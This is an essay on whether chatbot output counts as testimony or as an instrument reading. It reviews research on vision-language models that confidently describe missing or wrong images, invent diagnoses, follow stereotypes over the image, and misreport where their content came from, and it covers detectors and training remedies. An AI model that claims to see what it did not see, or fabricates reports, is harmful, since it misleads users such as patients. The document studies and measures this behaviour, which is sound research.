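Defenders of the popular view reply that Henry treats Bertha's words "merely as a natural sign", as one might treat smoke, and infers that there is a deer from a known correlation. Graham answers that Henry knows of no such correlation and responds to Bertha exactly as he would to anyone else. That seems right about Henry, but less clearly right about chatbot users. Graham himself says a belief is more testimony-based the more the hearer relies on the source, and less so the more the hearer relies on background knowledge. Someone who has checked sixty labels can rely on that background knowledge, almost as if reading a gauge, while a first-time user who just believes the reply is closer to Henry.

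One limit of applying Bertha's case to chatbots is that her reliability is fragile. If the original lesion healed, she would start sincerely reporting horses whenever she saw deer, and Henry would have no warning. Similarly, a model could become less reliable when a developer improves one part whose errors had offset another's, so the old version's track record is weak evidence about the new one.

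Second, a reliable source isn't enough for knowledge if the hearer only found it by luck. In another case of Lackey's that Graham uses, Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. She knows, and tells him it is six blocks east. But everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar, and Pierre could easily have asked one of them. Graham concludes that Pierre doesn't know where the tower is. Similarly, someone who downloads one of a dozen label-reading apps at random, and happens to get the only good one, doesn't know what a label says when the app reads it to them.

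### Freiman's two proposals

Lackey holds that testimony comes from persons, so she wouldn't call a chatbot's output testimony, even if users can learn from it as Henry learns from Bertha. Freiman agrees that the output isn't testimony, but he also denies that it is an instrument reading. He argues that accounts of instruments are about signs, such as the green light on a phone charger. Philosophers ask whether the light works and whether the user sees it properly, but they pay little attention to the proposition that the battery is full. This may show only that they chose simple examples, since a driver who reads a fuel gauge also comes to believe a proposition.

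Freiman's case against counting AI output as testimony is stronger. He finds that the standard theories assume a testifier intends to tell people something, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent, and can be trusted rather than merely relied on, and that machines meet none of these conditions. Christopher Green thinks machines can testify, because hearers understand machine speech with the same abilities they use for human speech and experience it in the same way. Freiman replies that this would blur the line between people and things. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, since those people did not intend to testify through it.

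He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Their source is not human, as with instruments, and their content comes in sentences, as with testimony. A year later, Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, added a name for the output itself. On his definition, a person gets knowledge from a conversational AI by "AI-testimony" if:

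1. the output states a proposition, or the person can infer one from it;
2. an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved;
3. the person perceives it in much the same way as testimony from a human;
4. the proposition is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads, and a phone that reads out a text message from your brother. A virtual assistant met it by looking up the number of Covid vaccine doses given worldwide and answering 2,414,347,324, a figure that no human had thought of telling the user. The third condition is a matter of degree, and a talking humanoid robot meets it better than a chat window does.

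The reply about the pill bottle meets the first three conditions, and if the bottle does expire in March, it meets the fourth. A lucky guess would meet them too, because none of the conditions requires the output to be reliable or to depend on the photograph. Read literally, then, the definition counts a true mirage as knowledge. Freiman probably means to identify a kind of source and leave its justification for later.

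In a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) similarly objects that introducing a new concept doesn't help anyone decide when to rely on the thing it names. The concept can also leave out cases that matter. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor sees that a chatbot wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a human selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. Weng Hong also considers a separate category unnecessary and accepts AI testimony without one.

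Bell's alternative is to reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, unless some difference between the two bears on the question. To choose between two human experts in a field you don't know, you would look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. You can choose between two AI systems in much the same way, because these things help show who is likely to be right. This is sensible, but it works less well for observation reports. When a human witness says "I saw it", we mostly worry about eyesight, memory and honesty. We rarely have to ask, as we do with an AI, whether the witness was present or was describing a scene that someone else had just suggested.

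### Informants and mere sources

Edward Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information, and Miranda Fricker developed the distinction. An informant is someone who conveys information to you, while a mere source is a state of affairs you can glean information from, such as a thermometer's reading. You can check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is honest or to argue with it.

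Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that users treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. They challenge what chatbots say, get annoyed by evasive answers, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction rather than just another output. But when a chatbot makes a claim about its own experiences, the same users dismiss it as mere output. Petruzella argues that this is inconsistent, and suspiciously convenient, because claims about experience are the ones that might create moral obligations.

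The evidence for this pattern is informal. It consists of readers' own experience, how companies design chatbots, and habits such as citing chatbots in discussions. Some switching is also reasonable. You might believe a neighbour about when the parcel came but not about why he opened it. Petruzella accepts that users should adjust their trust by subject and track record, but objects to dismissing a whole class of claims without looking at the evidence.

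"I can see it expires in March" contains claims of both sorts. The month is a claim about the bottle, and "I can see" is a claim about how the model got the month. A user who took Petruzella's advice would look for evidence on each, rather than accepting the second along with the first or dismissing it. The user could check the month by reading the label. To test the seeing as one would test a gauge, the user could photograph a bottle with a different date, ask the same question and find out whether the answer changes.

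Treating a chatbot as an informant can also mislead, because it may retract an answer only because the user objected. A retraction is evidence that the answer was wrong only if the model is more likely to retract wrong answers than right ones. A model that retracts whenever a user objects doesn't meet this condition. Fuel gauges don't have this problem, since a driver's objections don't change the reading.

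### One needle and many questions

A fuel gauge measures one quantity on a scale from empty to full. The driver knows what it measures, uses it only for that, and can often tell when it is broken, for instance because the needle hasn't moved for a hundred miles. But someone who has just asked a chatbot for the expiry date on a pill bottle can go on to ask how many pills are left, what the doctor wrote and whether the bottle looks tampered with. The answers are equally fluent whether or not the model is good at these tasks, so the user has no comparable sign that it is failing.

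The model's answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the photograph. A driver would replace a fuel gauge if its reading rose whenever she said she had probably filled up on Tuesday.

The instrument view's best reply is that reliability can be measured task by task. We have to judge people this way too, since a friend may know more about music than about politics. Reliability can vary even within a single skill. Fricker notes in *Unreliable Testimony* that someone can be reliable at adding small numbers and unreliable with long columns of large ones. On this approach, a model is more like a dashboard of gauges, some of which work well, than a single gauge.

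A model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some kinds of input. Suppose a model reads 900 labels in large print with 99% accuracy and 100 in small print with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, which is of little use to someone who needs a small-print label read.

It is hard to decide how narrowly to define the task. "Reading labels" is too broad, as the example shows. "Reading small print on a curved, glossy bottle in kitchen light" is much closer to what the user needs, but perhaps only twelve of the test photographs fit that description, and twelve correct readings are weak evidence of reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for any view that ties justification to reliability. Hospitals face it in practice when they choose which past cases to use in judging an AI that reads mammograms.

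The user also has to know which task the AI is performing, and a chat window, unlike a dashboard with labelled dials, looks the same for every question. Developers could supply some of what is missing by building, for example, an app that only reads expiry dates, shows the part of the photograph it took the date from, and gives no answer when the print is too small. The app would then report one quantity within a known range, and a user could learn to read it much as drivers learn to read a fuel gauge.

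## X-ray reports from models given no X-ray

You can test whether an instrument responds to what it measures by disconnecting the two and seeing whether the reading changes. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this to leading vision-language models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them about images without sending any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from skin lesions to newspapers and floor plans. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray", and the correct reply is that there is no X-ray.

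On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Also without images, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a brain scan, the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate, and exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. GPT-5 also judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or showed some uncertainty.

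Small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected how often models had mirages. When told to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction from developers, most of the models had mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Chat products had lower rates than the same companies' programming interfaces, which Asadi and colleagues used for the main test, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" raised the chat products' rates to similar levels. An app might well send such a line after a failed upload.

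The invented findings also tended to be serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from a missing mole photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray or pathology slide, 200 times for each type, always including the line about one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. A false alarm would probably send the patient to a doctor, who would look at a real scan. GPT-5's false report of clear lungs could do more harm, because people check a reassuring report less urgently.

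### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical, with all the images and video frames removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. For example, on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. That share isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers the share to 57%.

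The instructions for most of these benchmarks required the models to choose an answer. The scores therefore show how much the questions reveal about the answers, and are weaker evidence that a model would invent an answer if it were free to decline.

A further experiment shows how much a question can reveal about its answer. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists because only the model had trained on questions from the test. Still, a hospital that chose its software by this score would have chosen a model that can't process X-rays.

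GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 college subjects in MMMU-Pro, rose in five and stayed the same in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model picks up hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were there, and relies on more obvious clues when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the comparison changed two things at once. People who build benchmarks often use a guessing instruction to find questions that don't need the image, and whatever the cause of the drop, they will miss some of those questions.

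B-Clean, the researchers' own method, runs each model on a benchmark without images and without the guessing instruction. It discards every question that any model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Cleaning removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
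|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MMMU-Pro and on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, so a buyer who relied on the original scores might have picked the model that was worse at using images.

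The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of even a good benchmark. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because models get those wrong without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance.

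Asadi and colleagues treat the cleaned scores only as a comparison among the models used in the cleaning. They don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is worthless, and they leave the internal cause of mirages to later work.

### Two models that are right nine times in ten

A model's accuracy doesn't always show whether it uses the image. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 scans show a fracture. Model A always reports "no fracture", so it is right about the 900 healthy scans. Model B is right about 90% of the fractured scans and 90% of the healthy ones. That is 90 fractured scans and 810 healthy ones, or 900 in total, so both models are 90% accurate.

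A patient learns nothing from A's report of "no fracture", because the probability of a fracture is 10% both before and after it. B reports a fracture on 180 scans and is right about 90 of them, so a report of a fracture from B raises the probability to 50%. It reports no fracture on the other 820 and is wrong about 10 of them, so a report of no fracture lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

The likelihood ratio expresses this difference in one number. It is the probability of getting the report if there is a fracture, divided by the probability of getting the same report if there is none:

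- A reports "no fracture": 1 ÷ 1 = 1
- B reports "fracture": 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9
- B reports "no fracture": 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds of a fracture start at 1 to 9. B's report of a fracture makes them 9 to 9, or 50%, and its report of no fracture makes them 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. A's report multiplies them by 1, so they stay at 1 to 9.

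Robert Nozick made a similar argument about knowledge in 1981. He held that people know something only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A patient with a healthy arm who believes A's report has a true belief, but would have believed the same thing if the arm were broken. If B had read the scan, a broken arm would probably have led to a different report and a different belief.

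Whether a report tracks the truth is a question about one patient, while the likelihood ratio is an average over many. Suppose all the fractures B misses are hairline fractures. Its ratios are still 9 and 1/9, but if the only fracture a patient might have had was a hairline one, B's "no fracture" doesn't track the truth about that patient.

Many philosophers deny that all knowledge must track the truth. In Ernest Sosa's example, someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, yet would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way. Such cases have less force against requiring observation reports to track the truth. The patient can already be 90% confident of having no fracture because most scans at the clinic show none. A report presented as a reading of the scan should provide further evidence, which a report with a likelihood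 ratio of 1 does not.

### Why OpenAI's own test gave a lower rate

Seven months before *Mirage* appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported a similar test. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, so the 9% needs explaining.

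Training explains at least part of the difference. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks it could not do, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI then tested it on much the same problem. The two tests also differ in other ways. CharXiv covers only charts. OpenAI counted replies that its grader classed as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither hedged nor mentioned the missing image. OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version, whereas Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with reasoning switched off. Neither publication separates these factors, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

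Later models did not automatically keep this improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict instructions, such as to output only an integer, which left no room to say that the image was missing. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 deceptive 1.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. That figure covers all kinds of deception, so it can fall even if a model invents more answers about missing images.

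Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They asked each question with the right image, with a black one, with a wrong one of the same kind and with a wrong one of a different kind. When the image was black or wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without hedging 76% of the time, Kimi-K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (The published rates are a quarter lower, because they also count the requests with the right image in the total.)

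These rates are probably too high. The automatic judge looked only for signs of uncertainty, so it could flag a mirage when a model accurately described the wrong image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), people agreed with only about 48% of the mirages flagged by a judge of this type, and with about 60% of those flagged by a better judge that had a description of the image.

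The newer models did much better when the prompt asked them to classify the image as well as answer the question. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15% of the black or wrong images as suitable, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. Users can do the same by asking what the image shows and whether it fits the question. This works less well with weaker models, some of which accepted nearly every image.

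### Answers to a black rectangle

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested whether models answer questions about blank images because the blankness makes no difference to them internally. It used nine models with public weights, since the method needs the exact probabilities a model gives to words. Hong and Quan asked each model 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle instead. They measured whether the rectangle made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable, whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model answered anyway.

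In 47.8% of the 9,000 cases, the rectangle made sentences about a black image more probable and affected the answer, and the model refused to answer. In 28.1%, the rectangle had both effects, but the model still made up an answer. In 18.6%, it made the sentences more probable but hardly affected the answer, and in 5.6% it did not even make them more probable. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9% instead of 28.1% because its method counted many plain refusals as invented answers. Hong and Quan have withdrawn that figure.

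When given a black rectangle instead of an X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B made up answers to 1.1% of the questions and Molmo2-4B to 99.4%. Their accuracy with the real images was 75.8% and 71.3%, so accuracy is a poor guide to this difference. In both families that Hong and Quan compared, the larger model of a generation more often made up an answer even though it had registered the rectangle. The newer Qwen3-VL generation almost always refused to answer, which Hong and Quan suspect is due to changes in the later stages of training. That would fit what OpenAI did with GPT-5, but Hong and Quan's data can't rule out other differences between the generations as the cause.

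Two people read a sample of the replies. In 20 of 25 cases where the model had registered the rectangle and answered anyway, they found no sign in the text that the image was blank.

### How training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way these models learn. In training, a model receives an image, a question and the right answer. The lower the probability it gave to that answer, the larger the penalty, called the loss. One of their propositions compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores images, and finds that their average losses differ by

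I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V is the image, Q is the question, and H is the uncertainty about the answer given the terms after the bar. The difference is how much the image reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows the question.

In the fracture example, knowing only that 10% of scans show a fracture leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the scans always reveal whether the bone is broken, ignoring them adds 0.47 bits of loss per question. Suppose the question also mentions that the arm is bent at an odd angle, and that 99% of such arms are broken. Ignoring the scan then adds at most 0.08 bits. The added loss stays above zero as long as images carry some extra information, so the proposition shows only that the incentive to look can be weak. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of the model is trained extensively before it receives any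 images, which favors answers based on text from the start.

The incentive is weaker in some subjects than in others. Across the ten question types in the paper's own benchmark, access to the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

Their other proposition is about images that never occur in training. If every training question comes with the right image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do with a blank or wrong one, so training doesn't teach it to decline. If the model handles such cases by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question, it will answer roughly as if it had received the most likely one. This averaging is an assumption, but it would explain the serious diagnoses, because scans that show something noteworthy are more likely to be collected.

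Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of training examples directly by retraining one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of them. The table gives the percentage of replies that the better judge counted as mirages. The last column gives the percentage of questions that the model failed to answer when it had the right image.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other kind | Right image, no answer |
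|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

This is good evidence for the part of the second proposition that doesn't depend on averaging. Further training on only right images made mirages almost universal. The model that had practised declining black images declined all of them in the test, but it still answered over 90% of questions about wrong images. General practice at refusing unanswerable questions didn't help much either. The model mostly learned to decline only the kinds of useless image it had seen in training.

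### The price of teaching models to decline

The full remedy, TIDE, first trains the projector, which converts the image for the language model, to match each question with its own image better than with other images. It then trains the language model on each question with the right image, a black image and both kinds of wrong image, with instructions to decline unless the image is right. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage alone raised the mirage rate for useless images from 45.0% to 72.6%, so most of TIDE's benefit seems to come from practice at declining.

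Together, the two stages lowered the rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rate was between 45.0% and 88.2% before training and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. On MMStar, a benchmark from outside the training data, one model's rate also fell, from 38.0% to 5.2%. Since people agreed with only some of the judge's verdicts, the true rates before and after training are probably lower.

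After training, models also decline to answer more often when they have the right image. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of these questions, compared with 2.6% before training. One run on another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it left 44.3% of answerable questions unanswered, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Whether fewer mirages justify more unanswered questions depends on the use. A person who photographs a pill bottle can take another photograph when the model declines, but a blind person who gets no answer to one question in four may well go back to a model that always answers.

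Most of the remaining mirages involve a wrong image of the same kind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had mirages on 24.4% of these images on average, against 0.4% of black images. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. A question about a particular metal implant doesn't fit a chest X-ray without one, and a model could learn to detect that. But a model can answer "Are the lungs clear?" from any chest X-ray, even another patient's. The two people who labelled a sample of these cases disagreed on 46 out of 140. The hospital's software has to check that the scan belongs to the right patient, because the model often can't detect a mismatch.

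### Detecting mirages from outside and inside the model

People who use somebody else's model can't retrain it, but they can check whether the image suits the question before they accept an answer. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. Their method compares the question with small patches of the image at successive layers of CLIP. When the image suits the question, the patches that match it best tend to match more and more closely in the later layers. The check takes under a fifth of a second and works with any vision-language model.

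CLIP alone let through 10% of the black or wrong images. A combined detector, which also used the vision-language model's own classification of the image, let through 8% to 10%, depending on the model, and sorted images more accurately overall. Ahmed and colleagues found that such detectors could match their retrained model on mirages, but left fewer correct answers when the question came with the right image, because a detector can only discard answers.

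On chest X-rays from ReXVQA, the CLIP method was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another one. Even where the method works, it shows only that the image is relevant, so a model that receives a relevant image and misreads it will still pass the check.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two open models using probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. In the main part of the network, probes given activity only from the run with the image told the two apart with up to 75% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy reached 98% when the probes were also given activity from the run without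 the image. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing the two runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the text and ignores images. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. They think better-written questions could reduce the first kind but not the second. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on a set of radiology questions that can rarely be answered from the text. They have not altered the model's internal activity to see whether the mirages change, which would be a much stronger test.

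### What remains of the default right to believe

Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a report unless they have a reason not to. Mirage rates apply only when the image is missing, so whether a high rate gives users such a reason depends on how often that happens. If one upload in 1,000 fails and the model describes every image that arrives, then even at o3's mirage rate of 86.7%, fewer than one description in 1,000 would be a mirage. The risk is lower still when the user can see the photograph in the conversation, though an app can display a photograph that never reached the model. The risk is higher when one program passes images to another and nobody is watching, because a single fault could drop every image for a week.

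The results are stronger evidence against the idea that a detailed, confident description is itself a sign that the model received an image. If o3 always describes an image that arrives and describes a missing one 86.7% of the time, its description has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the image having arrived, which is almost no evidence. On the same assumption, GPT-5's rate of 9% gives a ratio of about 11. A default right to believe "I can see" is therefore much easier to defend for a model that reliably reports when it can't. Users have no good way to tell from the replies which sort of model they have, so they need test results, as reductionists have long argued.

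Removing the image is a good way to test whether a model admits that an image is missing, and how much a benchmark's wording reveals about the answers. It is a poorer test of whether the model uses the images it receives. Without a scan, model B might guess "no fracture" because most scans at the clinic show none. Given a healthy scan, it would read the scan and report "no fracture" again. Because the answers match, the second report would look like a mirage even though the model had used the scan. Ben-Levi and colleagues' labels have the same weakness. A model that always declines when there is no image can still misread the images it receives.

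A tester can learn more by changing the image than by removing it. The tester can ask the same question about scans of broken and unbroken arms and count how often the model reports "no fracture" for each. Model B would report it for 10% of the broken arms and 90% of the unbroken ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9 (10% divided by 90%). Model A would report it for every arm, which gives a ratio of 1.

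## The eagle reported as a parrot

A picture of a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder suits this kind of test. A model may report that the bird is a parrot because pirates in stories keep parrots, even though the model received the picture and it plainly shows an eagle. This error is called prior override: the model answers from what is typical when the image shows something else. It matters most where people want a model to notice something unusual, such as an abnormal scan or an altered document.

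Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, collected 2,320 such conflicts, each pairing an image with a statement for the model to complete. They first gave each model the statement alone and counted the conflict only if the model preferred the typical answer, "parrot". They then added the image and compared the probabilities the model gave to "parrot" and "eagle". If "eagle" was more probable, they classified the model's answer as following the image.

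On the main set of pictures, which are synthetic and made to defy common sense, each of the eleven models followed the image in between 64% and 82% of the conflicts. All the models had public weights, and most were small. When Vankadaru and DuTell gave three of them a blank grey picture instead, nearly all the answers that had followed the original image disappeared, so those answers did depend on the image.

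### Clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise to them, and fitted a formula to the results:

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − b π + c

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the image overrides the prior. The picture's clarity, τ, is 1 for a clean picture and falls towards 0 as blur increases. The prior's strength, π, is how strongly the model favoured "parrot" before it had the picture. The weights a and b determine how much each matters, and c is a constant.

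For the model LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31. A blur 8 pixels wide lowers τ to 1/65, which multiplies the odds that the model follows the image by about 0.27. If the model would have followed the clean image 75% of the time, it should follow the blurred one about 45% of the time. If the prior is stronger and the model would have followed the clean image only 60% of the time, it should follow the blurred one about 29% of the time. The blur multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases because the formula has no term for an interaction between the cues. Vankadaru and DuTell found no need for such a term for most of their models.

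The formula is only a rough guide. In one run on LLaVA-1.5, this blur lowered the image's share of wins from 78% to 38%, whereas a factor of 0.27 would have lowered it only to 49%. Both weights were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models, but together the two cues explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer won. So a blurry picture and a strong stereotype make prior override more likely, but you can't tell from them which pictures a model will misreport.

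### The object that carries the evidence

The image's influence comes mostly from the object that contradicts the prior. When Vankadaru and DuTell turned only the eagle grey, the model's preference shifted towards "parrot". Greying a patch of the same size elsewhere hardly mattered. They also blurred whole pictures and found that restoring only the object, typically about a tenth of the pixels, increased how often the model favoured the image over the prior by 10 to 35 percentage points on all nine models they tried.

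When a picture was already clear, sharpening the object or raising its contrast never reliably increased the wins, and cropping the picture to the object reduced them on eight of nine models. A user therefore has reason to replace a blurred photograph with a better one, but gains nothing by editing a sharp one.

Corrections inside the model also had limited success. Vankadaru and DuTell identified the 20 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the network, that contributed most to putting the image's answer into the output. Tripling the strength of their signal reversed 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior instead of the image. On a second set of pictures, this worked better than making the same change to randomly chosen heads in only five of nine models. The models use the same route when the picture agrees with the prior, so there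 is no separate fault for a developer to switch off.

These findings carry over only partly to ordinary photographs. On pairs of photographs with opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, three models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. But the contradicting object no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture, probably because the prior was mostly a tendency to favor "yes" or "no".

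### What "parrot" and "eagle" are worth as evidence

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models. When the pictures were clean, the models' answers matched the image in 90.1% of the conflicts for GPT-6.1 Sol, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Under the strongest blur, the figures fell to 76%, 84% and 91%. These percentages are approximate because they exclude the 10% to 12% of replies to clean pictures that matched neither answer, and because the models ran with little reasoning.

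Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol always reports a parrot correctly. It also reports "parrot" for about 10% of the eagles, so the answer "parrot" has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of a parrot. The ratio falls to about 4 under the strongest blur. The answer "eagle" is much stronger evidence, because a pirate would not lead the model to guess an eagle. In general, a report that contradicts what the model would have guessed deserves more trust than one that agrees with it.

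A user can ask the same question in a new conversation without the picture to find out what the model would have guessed. If both answers are "parrot", the user should check the picture themselves.

### Telling what is seen from what is inserted

A model that reports seeing a parrot when the idea did not come from the picture has also misreported where the idea came from. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined "reality monitoring". Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested whether vision-language models have a similar ability. In these models, a concept such as "dog" corresponds to a pattern of internal activity. The researchers told the model that they might insert a "thought", and asked it to name the main object in the picture, say whether there was an inserted thought, and name that thought.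 They then added a concept's pattern to the model's internal activity while it was writing its answer.

When shown a plain grey picture, Gemma-3-27B named the inserted concept, without listing it as visible, in 35% of 150 trials. It reported an insertion in three of 972 trials that had none. When the researchers inserted a concept but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model named the concept 3% of the time, so a general tendency to say the inserted concept doesn't fully explain the 35%. None of the other five models clearly showed the same ability.

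Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3% when the picture showed an unrelated object. The wording of the prompt mattered almost as much. The original prompt said that an inserted thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the success rate with a grey picture fell to 10%, and the model listed the concept as visible in 65% of trials, up from 23%.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then asked the model for one-sentence captions of 108 ordinary photographs, without mentioning thoughts. When they inserted the concept of an object that wasn't in the photograph at the positions that hold the image, up to 87% of the captions mentioned the object, compared with none without an insertion. Answers to direct questions changed much less. When asked whether the object was in the photograph, the model answered "yes" 7% of the time without an insertion and 12% to 19% of the time with one.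 Inserting an unrelated concept had a similar effect on these answers.

The 87% is weaker evidence against the model's reports than it seems, because changing the numbers that represent the picture is close to changing the picture, and a model that described its input faithfully would mention the new object. Inserting the object while the model is answering is more like imagining something. This put the object into 5% of captions at the usual strength and 42% at double strength.

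The experiment shows that a model can give the same confident description of an object whether the object came from the picture or from somewhere else. These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use, because nobody inserts concepts into a chatbot when it is reading, say, a pill bottle. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary false descriptions arise this way, and its main results come from one model.

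### Jill and the angry face

Expectations may affect human perception too. *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (Siegel, 2011) describes Jill, who believes that Jack is angry with her, which makes his face look angry to her. She then takes his face as further evidence that he is angry. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle, in which Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he later tells it back to her. It would be silly for Jill to become much more confident because Jack agrees.

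Siegel argues against dogmatism, the view that if something looks a certain way to you, you are justified in believing it is that way unless you have a defeater. Non-reductionists say much the same about testimony. Jill isn't aware of any defeater, so dogmatism implies that Jack's face gives her new support for her belief. Siegel finds this implausible, because Jill is really checking her belief against itself.

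Expectations can also improve perception. Siegel's example is a radiologist whose training may make an X-ray look different to her, so that she gets more information from it than a novice would. A model's prior can help similarly. Most pirates' birds are parrots, so "parrot" is a sensible guess when the picture is too blurred to show the bird. Vankadaru and DuTell's formula has a similar form to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, which adds the logarithm of the prior odds to a term for the strength of the evidence. However, they did not test whether the models give each cue the right weight.

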